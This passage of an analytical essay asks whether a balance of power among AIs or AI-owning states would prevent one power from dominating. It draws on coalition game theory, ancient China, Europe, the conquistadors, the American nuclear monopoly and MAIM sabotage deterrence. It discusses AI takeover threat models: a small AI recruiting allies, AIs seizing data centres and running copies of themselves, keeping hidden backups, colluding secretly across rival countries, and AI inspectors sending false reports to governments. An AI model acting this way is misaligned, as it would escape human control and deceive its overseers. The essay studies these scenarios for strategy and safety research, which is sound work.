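If they had to divide the gains in this way, the 3 and the 4 would each do best with the other, so they would join together and remove the 5. But the 5 could offer the 4 a 60% share and keep 40% rather than get nothing. The bidding could go on indefinitely, as with the three programs dividing a prize, so the loser may be the one that hasn't found a partner when the bidding stops.

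Better defences can have the same effect as binding promises. So far, a group has needed more than half of the remaining power to remove the others. The next table shows what happens to the 3, the 4 and the 5 if defence is easier and attackers need a larger share, still without binding promises.

| Share of power that attackers must exceed | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | All survive |
| 58% | The 3 and the 4 remove the 5 |
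| 60% | The 4 and the 5 remove the 3 |
| 65% | The 3 and the 5 remove the 4 |
| 70% | The 4 and the 5 remove the 3 |
| 80% | All survive |

If attackers need 58% of all power, the 3 can safely help to remove the 5, because the 4 would then have only 57% of the remaining power, too little to remove the 3. A moderate improvement in defence can therefore make the world less safe, because it also protects the attackers from each other. If attackers need three-quarters of all power or more, no pair can remove the third AI.

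The destruction a war would cause also protects the weaker AIs. The 4 and the 5 already have three-quarters of the total between them, so they would end up with less than they have now if removing the 3 destroyed more than a quarter of the total. The 3 and the 4 would gain from removing the 5 only if the war destroyed less than about 42% of the total.

This protection might not be enough against AIs that can commit to carrying out threats. The merged 4 and 5 could commit to attacking unless the 3 surrendered. The 3 couldn't win, so it might surrender before a war destroyed anything.

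### If everyone signs first

The three AIs could prevent this by all binding themselves together before any two of them did. Millidge suggests that AIs in a stalemate could similarly agree to share the universe according to how much power each has on Earth. He calls this "an obvious equilibrium solution", although it isn't possible in games of pure rivalry.

Whether all three AIs would agree depends on what they expect to happen otherwise. Suppose that without an agreement, two will merge and remove the third, and each is equally likely to be the one removed.

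| AI | Share if all three agree | Average share if two merge | Average share if the war also destroys a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 27% | 21% |
| 4 | 33% | 34% | 27% |
| 5 | 42% | 39% | 31% |

The 3 and the 4 would slightly prefer fighting to agreeing if war destroyed nothing, but all three would do better by agreeing if it destroyed a fifth of everything.

But an AI that already has a reliable partner may gain more from war than from an agreement. If the 4 were sure of the 3's help, it could expect 46% even after the losses from war, compared with 33% from an agreement between all three. The three therefore have to agree before any two of them are sure of each other. This could be difficult if the AIs arrive at different times, or if two of them come from the same developer and can check each other's code more easily.

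Merging all three AIs would create a singleton, since only one agent would remain. A promise never to attack each other would not be enough. The AIs could still compete for territory, customers and discoveries, and no single agency would decide who got what. The 5 might keep its promise and still outgrow the others until it owned nearly everything.

To prevent that, the 3 and the 4 could insist on fixed shares of all future resources. The three AIs would also have to agree on who could build where and how to divide whatever they found. If the agreement could be enforced against every member, it would probably count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, even though the AIs would still have different goals.

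An agreement of this kind could leave weaker parties worse off than the original balance did. In the model of Acemoglu and his colleagues, the party with power 1.5 survived only because the party with power 3 needed protection from the party with power 4. Once the two stronger parties can bind themselves to leave each other alone, the party with power 3 no longer needs the weakest party's help.

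## Balance and conquest among states in history

The coalition models make different predictions about which powers survive, and small changes in their assumptions can change whether a party survives. States have competed for thousands of years with no government above them, so their history is a rough check on these models. Some groups of rival states stayed divided for centuries, and others ended under one ruler.

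### Waltz's theory

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known reason to expect power to stay divided among states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumes that each state wants at least to survive and that nobody else will protect it. A state that sees a rival growing too strong can build up its own economy and army, or strengthen its alliances and try to break up the rival's. States that do neither suffer for it, and others learn from their example. Waltz therefore expects balances of power to form whether or not anybody wants them. If a balance breaks down, it "will be restored in one way or another". The theory doesn't predict peace or the survival of every state. Poland's neighbours divided up the last of its territory in 1795 and went on balancing against each other.

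Robert Gilpin argued that as a state expands, each new conquest tends to cost more and bring in less. Armies weaken as they move farther from home, an effect the economist Kenneth Boulding called the "loss-of-strength gradient", and conquered people can be expensive to govern.

Waltz thought his theory held wherever political units compete freely, and he mentioned the Warring States of ancient China as an example. That competition ended in 221 BC, when one state finished conquering the others.

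### Testing the theory outside Europe

Waltz's theory grew mainly out of European history, so European history can't show that the theory holds everywhere. Nine scholars therefore looked at other places and times. They published their results in an article, "Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History" (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007).

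The researchers tested the claims that states usually respond to a potential conqueror by balancing against it and that, as a result, most systems of states have two or more great powers most of the time. They counted a system as balanced, rather than dominated by one power, if it had at least two great powers of roughly comparable strength.

Their eight case studies, two of which are about Rome, cover seven systems. The outcomes below are a simplified summary of the history.

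| System | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated for over a century, then fell to the Babylonians and Medes |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BC | Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece, and Athens and Sparta became rivals |
| Mediterranean | From about 200 BC | Rome defeated every other great power |
| India | About 600–232 BC | One kingdom, Magadha, grew into an empire covering most of the subcontinent |
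| China | 656–221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas dominated large regions until Spain conquered them |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China was usually dominant, and its neighbours rarely combined against it |

In six of the seven cases, one power dominated for a long time, at least regionally. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that evidence from outside Europe contradicts much of what scholars usually believe about balances of power. In Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon, who had reviewed four books on the subject, agreed that the evidence refutes the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory. He thought a weaker version might be defensible without the claim that competition between states leads to a balance in the system as a whole.

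This history is evidence against the view that a balance among AIs would maintain itself. But dominance requires much less than becoming a single power. China couldn't stop Japan from invading Korea in 1592, though it helped to drive the Japanese out, and Assyria was dominant but was later destroyed. Of the seven outcomes, the Chinese, Roman and Indian ones come closest to a single power, but each of these empires had neighbours it didn't rule.

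The result also depends on whether we measure how long systems stayed divided or how they ended. Kaufman and colleagues count the decades that systems spent with different numbers of great powers. If we call ancient China divided until 260 BC, when Qin destroyed the army of its strongest remaining rival, it was divided for 396 of the 435 years from 656 to 221 BC, or 91%. Waltz's theory would do well by this measure, and would have been a good guide for people living in the first three centuries, even though the system ended in total conquest.

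### Land powers and sea powers

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, agree that balance-of-power theory doesn't hold everywhere. They studied the alliances of the past five centuries and found that European states often combined against a state that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. When naval and global economic power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller. States allied with it more often than against it, and in larger groups.

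Levy and Thompson explain this by what the leading powers wanted. A land power that grows may take its neighbours' territory, while sea powers such as Britain were more interested in access to markets. There may have been more balancing at sea than this suggests. In a thesis on early modern navies, Janzekovic argues that historians have neglected the subject and that states did react to changes in each other's sea power.

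An AI company that grew by selling cheap services would be more like a sea power than a land power. Its customers would benefit from its growth, and might join it for protection against a more aggressive rival. A leader that outgrew everyone else would therefore be harder to stop than one that attacked. However, the leading sea powers never became singletons, and they met so little resistance partly because they left other great powers alone.

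Coalitions may form more reliably when there are only three powers. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, examined three such systems and concluded that the two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest. But he also finds these systems more warlike than those with two great powers or with many. If one of the three suddenly declines, each of the others has a strong incentive to seize what it has before the other does. The formal models in which three powers can be safe because no two trust each other may therefore overstate how peaceful such a balance would be.

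### How Qin defeated six rivals

In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Hui asks why ancient China came under one ruler while Europe from 1495 to 1815 did not. Both had frequent wars, shifting alliances and independent territorial states. She argues that balance-of-power theories like Kenneth Waltz's describe only what holds a conqueror back, and that a conqueror can counter these obstacles by dividing its opponents, using deceit and brutality, and reforming its own government. Hui concludes that universal conquest is "no less possible" than a balance of power.

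In the early fourth century BC, Qin was one of seven major states and had lost land to its neighbour Wei. From the 350s, its minister Shang Yang reorganised the state for war. Officials registered every household and gave farmers land in return for taxes and military service. Soldiers could earn higher rank by killing enemies, and appointed officials replaced hereditary lords in local government.

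Hui calls such changes "self-strengthening reforms" and argues that they did more than enlarge armies. A state with capable officials can supply distant campaigns and collect taxes from the people it conquers. If it promotes people for ability instead of birth, it is likely to get better strategists. It also needs fewer allies, so it has to share less of what it wins.

An example shows why it matters whether a state gains more from conquest than it loses. Suppose the strongest state has a strength of 6 and each of its six rivals has a strength of 4. The rivals could easily defeat it together, but it fights them one at a time and wins each war because each opponent is weaker.

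| Change in the leader's strength after each conquest | Conquests before it is stronger than all remaining rivals combined |
|---|---|
| Loses 1 | Never, because after two conquests it is no stronger than the next rival |
| Stays the same | 5 |
| Gains 2 | 4 |
| Gains 4 | 3 |

If conquered land takes more resources to hold than it provides, the leader stops expanding even if no other state opposes it, as Gilpin expected. But if the leader can use everything it takes, the other states have to unite before its third conquest to stop it.

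Qin's rivals formed alliances against it, and some of these won battles, but they rarely lasted. Hui points out that every state would like someone else to do the fighting, and that each can instead, for example, stay neutral, make concessions or join the stronger side. Qin encouraged these choices. According to the traditional history, in 313 BC its envoy promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* was about 400 metres) if he would break with his ally Qi. When the king did so, the envoy claimed to have promised only six. Chu attacked Qin in anger, without Qi's help, and lost.

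The other states also balanced against the wrong opponent. In 286 BC Qi, then about as strong as Qin, annexed a smaller state. Five states, including Qin, combined against Qi and overran most of it in 284 BC. Waltz's theory would predict such a coalition, but the coalition crippled the state best able to resist Qin.

Qin later adopted a policy of befriending distant states while attacking nearby ones. In 260 BC it defeated Zhao and killed the soldiers who surrendered, supposedly about 400,000. In 247 BC five states under a general from Wei drove Qin's army back. Qin then spent a fortune spreading rumours that the general wanted to be king, and the king of Wei dismissed him. From 230 to 221 BC Qin conquered the six remaining states one after another, and Qi stayed out of the fighting until it was the only one of the six left.

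Much of this story comes from Sima Qian, who wrote more than a century later under the next dynasty, so the neat tricks and enormous death tolls are suspect. The order of the conquests is much more certain. The Qin dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years of its victory, but the Han had reunited most of its territory by 202 BC. Similarly, the first singleton might fall without the world returning to a lasting balance.

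### Why Europe stayed divided

Prospect's *The 500 year war*, a review of Brendan Simms's history of Europe, traces the struggle over whether one power would dominate the continent, from Charles V in the sixteenth century through Napoleon to Hitler and Stalin. None of them managed to rule all of Europe.

In Hui's theory, it matters how would-be conquerors paid for their wars. Many European rulers hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold government offices instead of building a strong administration. These methods raised money and armies quickly, but left rulers dependent on people they didn't control. Philip II of Spain, Charles V's son, defaulted on his debts four times. In 1576 his unpaid soldiers sacked Antwerp, one of the richest cities he ruled, and drove provinces that had stayed loyal into an alliance with the rebels.

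Napoleon came much closer to repeating Qin's success. Revolutionary France had introduced mass conscription, and he ruled through appointed officials. He was also good at fighting his opponents separately. In 1805 Prussia stayed neutral while he defeated Austria and Russia, and the next year he crushed Prussia. Austria and Prussia both supplied troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812. They joined Russia and Britain in the coalition that defeated him only after that campaign had destroyed most of his army.

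The coalition that Waltz would have expected therefore came late, after distance and lack of supplies had destroyed much of the French army. Before that, several of Europe's great powers had made the same mistakes as Qin's rivals but survived. Austria lost four wars to France between 1797 and 1809 and could still fight in 1813. Prussia used the years after its defeat to reform its army. Britain, protected by the sea, kept paying other states to fight.

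It is hard to tell from two cases which difference mattered most. Qin had mountains around its heartland as well as better administration, and none of its rivals was an equivalent of Britain. Hui thinks the outcome depends on particular historical conditions, so her comparison is better evidence that a balance can fail than that any one reform will make it fail.

### Small forces in divided countries

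Qin was already a major state when it began its conquests, but Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a very small force can sometimes conquer a large region. From these three examples, he argues that an AI might take over the world with a tiny share of the world's resources.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within about two years had conquered the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at a meeting that was supposed to be peaceful. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean, though some of his opponents had more cannons.

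Kokotajlo thinks better weapons were only part of the reason. The invaders also had experience of conquest, made good plans, and knew when to make and break promises. All three found local allies, even though the invaders were quarrelling among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side later fought a civil war.

Several readers objected that he had underestimated disease. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed their emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war. By some estimates, the epidemic killed more than half the population within a few years. Smallpox also struck the Aztecs between Cortés's first visit to their capital and his final attack. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa, where people had resistance to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

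Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% loss of population would leave the invaders vastly outnumbered. A force that conquered a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. One critic answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people can end up with less than a tenth of its strength, because its leadership and food supply may also collapse. Kokotajlo also pointed out that Afonso had no epidemic to help him. Kokotajlo first limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long history books.

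The allied armies are a bigger problem for the comparison. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors in the final attack, so Spaniards made up only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in size. This was mostly a war between a local empire and its local enemies. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and ended up ruling them, which is more surprising than the victory.

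The three examples are also all successes. Kokotajlo denies that he chose them selectively. He argues that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and he thinks there were few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513, which left other merchants a trade route through the Red Sea.

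The examples show that adding up everyone else's resources can greatly overstate the opposition a small AI would face, though not that it could usually win. A weak AI might gain the use of a country's army by offering to help it against another country. Kokotajlo imagines humans with AI advisers defeating other humans, until the advisers are the real rulers. A coalition against the strongest power could even help a new one take over, as happened when the Aztecs' enemies allied with the Spanish.

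After these conquests, Spain and Portugal were still separate powers with competing claims, and other Europeans soon challenged both. People in Mexico lost their independence to Spain even though no single power ruled the world.

### What might differ for AIs

Rival AIs would have many of the same reasons Qin's neighbours had to let someone else resist the leader. They could also misjudge who the leader was. But several of the constraints that held empires back might be much weaker for AIs.

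Distance is one obstacle to conquest. Suppose a leader is twice as strong as its rival at home, and its forces lose 20% of their remaining strength for every 1,000 kilometres they travel. It will lose its advantage after about 3,100 kilometres. If the loss is only 5%, the advantage lasts for about 13,500 kilometres, enough to reach most of the world. An attack through computer networks might lose almost no strength over distance, but an AI that needed to seize power stations or chip factories would still have to move machines or persuade people already there.

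Slow communication hurt both conquerors and coalitions. A king in Chu couldn't quickly check what Qin had promised the other states. AIs willing to show each other their offers could compare them within seconds, which would make Qin's diplomacy harder to repeat. But a conqueror could use the same speed to direct attacks everywhere at once, leaving the others no time to confer.

Governing conquered territory might change most. Empires had to persuade, pay or frighten the people they conquered, and their own commanders often disobeyed, as Cortés did. An AI that captured a data centre could delete its rival and run copies of itself on the same chips. If the copies stayed loyal, the AI could use nearly everything it took, as in the last row of the table of conquests. The Spaniards also needed local people to work in their mines and fields, but an AI with enough robots could conquer a country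 without governing its people.

Europe's balance also depended on states being able to lose a war and recover. Austria survived its defeats by France and joined the coalition of 1813. AIs with hidden backups might recover faster than Austria did. But if the first successful attack destroyed its target for good, the survivors would have to form a coalition while the leading AI was still winning.

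## The American nuclear monopoly and deterrence between AI powers

Unlike Qin, the United States did not use its lead to conquer its rivals. It had the world's only atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. People who doubt that the first superintelligence would take over often cite this case. It supports their view only if the United States could have taken control and chose not to.

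### A small arsenal

The American government kept the size of its arsenal secret and released these figures decades later.

| Date | Atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| End of 1945 | 2 |
| Mid-1946 | 9 |
| Mid-1947 | 13 |
| Mid-1948 | 50 |
| Mid-1949 | 170 |

The early bombs were also hard to use. According to the historian David Rosenberg, a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them.

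In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industry. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

The United States could therefore have killed millions of people without gaining control of the Soviet Union, let alone the world, so it never had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. The bomb didn't even stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948.

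The American arsenal grew thirteenfold between mid-1947 and mid-1949, so a government that wanted to attack would have had good reason to wait. But the monopoly ended just as the arsenal was becoming large.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to use its lead to bargain instead. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would also inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

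The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban on the bombs first and controls later. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States was still armed, and those inspectors might have found targets for American bombers. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. Two AIs that hand over their resources to a successor have the same problem of who goes first.

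At the end of 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't work without Soviet consent, and it was never adopted. The plan would have created something like Bostrom's enforcement agency, though for only one technology.

### Why there was no preventive war

Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet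 cities unless the Soviet army left eastern Germany.

The best-documented reason why President Truman's government didn't follow this advice is that it was militarily weak. Its armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to about 1.6 million in two years, and it might have lost Western Europe in a war.

Values probably mattered too. In 1948 Truman told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children. In 1950 he publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators. But he had ordered two atomic bombings in 1945, so his objection was not absolute.

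Ignorance also made it easier for the United States to wait. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953. The Soviets tested their first bomb eight weeks later. American planners also knew little about their potential targets, and often relied on old maps and captured German photographs.

By 1954 the United States had well over a thousand nuclear weapons, many more than the Soviet Union, so military weakness was less of a reason for restraint. President Eisenhower still rejected preventive war. He asked his officers what they would do with a ruined country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok. But by then the Soviet Union could have struck back with nuclear weapons, at least against America's allies.

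There was therefore no year in which the United States could both win easily and avoid serious retaliation. The case is good evidence that a large technological lead can fail to give a country control, but it is poor evidence of how a leader with a decisive advantage would behave. Bostrom thinks an AI with that kind of advantage would show less restraint than people do.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

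Groves wanted the leader to stop other countries from catching up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect the countries behind to stop the leader. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" (MAD) of nuclear deterrence. It works in five steps:

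1. One state's AI project comes close to giving it dominance over the others.
2. A rival notices and concludes that its own survival is at risk.
3. The rival threatens to sabotage the project, and may begin with small attacks to show that it is serious.
4. The first state expects to lose the project before it is finished, so it holds back or accepts inspections.
5. Each state can do this to the other, so neither races ahead.

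Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and a threat of sabotage can work even if nobody could prove who had carried it out.

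Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat would deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, they argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well continue.

Suppose a state values dominance at 1 and the present balance at 0.6, and its project will succeed unless a rival sabotages it. If successful sabotage just returns the state to the present balance, no threat of sabotage will make it stop. If sabotage leaves it with 0.5, because it has wasted money and time, it will stop only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 80%. If failure always leads to a wider war worth 0, that threshold falls to 40%, so in this example the prospect of war deters the state more than the wasted money and time do.

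Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less threatening kinds of research. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would also learn how far it meant to go.

### Seeing the danger in time

A state can't stop a project it doesn't know about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways spying could fail. The United States might see China collecting advanced chips and attack, even though China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design that let China reach superintelligence first.

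Better algorithms are easier to hide than data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which needed much less money and equipment than comparable American models. The CIA made the same kind of mistake about the Soviet bomb, which left the United States no chance to act before the test.

Better warning systems can't remove both errors at once. Suppose a state reviews its rival's progress every three months, and each review has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Over five years, the chance of at least one is

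1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If the state demanded stronger evidence before acting, it would have fewer false alarms but miss more real dangers. Spying creates another problem, because a spy who can report on a rival's model may also be able to steal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They are right that dropping MAIM wouldn't make Chinese laboratories easier to see. But if states adopt a policy of acting on what they see, their mistakes will do more harm.

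### Where the line would be

The clearest line that MAIM's supporters propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that this line leaves very little time to respond, and that states could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. If each new model made AI research 10% faster, no single step would seem worth a war, but 25 of them would make research almost eleven times as fast.

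The essay also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections, a state may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. These activities are easier to monitor, but a line there would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

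Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, under most projections, recursive AI development would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

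The power grid may be a poor comparison, though, because an attacker gains little from a slightly larger blackout, while a state may gain a great deal from going slightly further in AI research. Vague limits probably work less well when each step towards them is valuable.

### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Large data centres are expensive, hot and hard to bury, and they depend on fragile supply chains. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that a major power could cripple today's AI projects. The cyberattacks that AI models carried out on test networks in 2026 make their conclusion somewhat more plausible.

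MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project rather than end it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, players for the United States and China have commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued at a slower pace.

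A delay might still be enough to preserve a balance. If the leader is seven months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months leaves it only one month ahead. But if each side delays the other by six months, the gap stays at seven months.

The attacker must also expect the conflict to stay small. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an escalation ladder from spying and covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, to wider hostilities. They suggest building data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

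Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the target of sabotage can make threats of its own. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Their choice depends on how bad they expect domination to be. Suppose they value the present balance at 1, domination at 0.8 and nuclear war at 0. They should attack only if sabotage is more than four times as likely to succeed as to start a nuclear war. If they value domination at only 0.2, success need only be more than a quarter as likely as nuclear war. If China believed American promises to respect its independence, it would therefore be less likely to attack, but this would also weaken the threat that is supposed to slow the United States down.

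In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack American AI development effectively enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and they concern a slowdown rather than a balance that lasts for decades.

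### A race that defeats its purpose

MAIM's supporters accept that states will be tempted to race and want to deter them with threats. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing also give states reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this.

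If both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished, for the same reason that a declining power may start a preventive war. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies could steal the results, the United States would gain no lasting lead, and if they couldn't, China would have more reason to attack. Moving the whole project to one secure site would also make it easier to destroy.

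An American project that escaped attack would face two further dangers. A system able to defeat every army on Earth would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people giving it orders would have the same advantage over the rest of the United States as over China, and might use it to end American democracy.

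Katzke and Futerman therefore think that the two countries are in a *trust dilemma*, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, and will race only if it expects the other to race. The table shows example payoffs for such a dilemma, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will too. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, similarly says that the worse a race would be, the less perfect inspections have to be.

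But the result depends heavily on how much a state expects to gain from winning alone. If that were worth 9 instead of 2, A would have to be more than 50% sure that B would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, A would race whatever B did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government confident that it could control its AI, protect its data centres and keep its constitution might see the payoffs this way.

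Danger alone doesn't stop a race either. In an example from the paper, the United States thinks building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of human extinction. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as extinction, so it goes ahead. For the United States to hold back, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10%.

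### Developments in 2026

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

An incident channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which is one requirement for a stable form of MAIM. The announcement also shows that both governments consider advanced AI important enough for talks at the highest level. But a dialogue is not an agreement on limits or inspections, and it isn't evidence that either country would sabotage the other's data centres or slow down if threatened.

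Researchers at RAND have proposed alternatives to sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the systems that AI depends on more resilient. It draws on the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a first strike stabilised the nuclear rivalry by giving the other side less reason to launch one.

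This conflicts with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. A country that could withstand its rival's progress would have less reason to panic and attack. But if its own AI project were also resilient, its rival could no longer stop it.

### Two kinds of balance

All these proposals concern states that own AIs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate the others from people who expect it to lose control of the AI. Both groups expect very fast progress, but they disagree about whether the AI will obey. A balance of power between states can do much more about the danger of domination than about the danger of losing control.

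The number of powerful states need not match the number of independent AIs. One country could dominate the world while several AIs with different goals competed inside it. Or the United States and China could be equally powerful while their AIs secretly worked together, as they do in the race ending of *AI 2027*. That world would look balanced to diplomats even though its AIs formed a single bloc.

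MAIM could affect the AIs by stopping or delaying the projects that create them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a country's allies would have reason to worry about an intelligence recursion, because they would suffer too if it got out of control. A delay might give researchers time to learn how to control such systems. But Delaney describes the hoped-for outcome as the United States and China slowly increasing their AIs' capabilities together. If each country ended up with a superintelligence, it would still be unclear whether the two AIs would merge, fight or combine against humans.

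The threat of attack may not deter an AI that has stopped obeying its owner. A government holds back because an attack could destroy its data centres, and it could perhaps lose a war. An AI with copies in other countries could survive a missile strike that destroyed its owner's project.

Such an AI might also be able to mislead both governments. Hendrycks and Khoja expect AI-assisted inspections of data centres to help states check on each other. If the inspecting AIs sided with the ones they inspected, Washington and Beijing could both receive reports that nothing was wrong.
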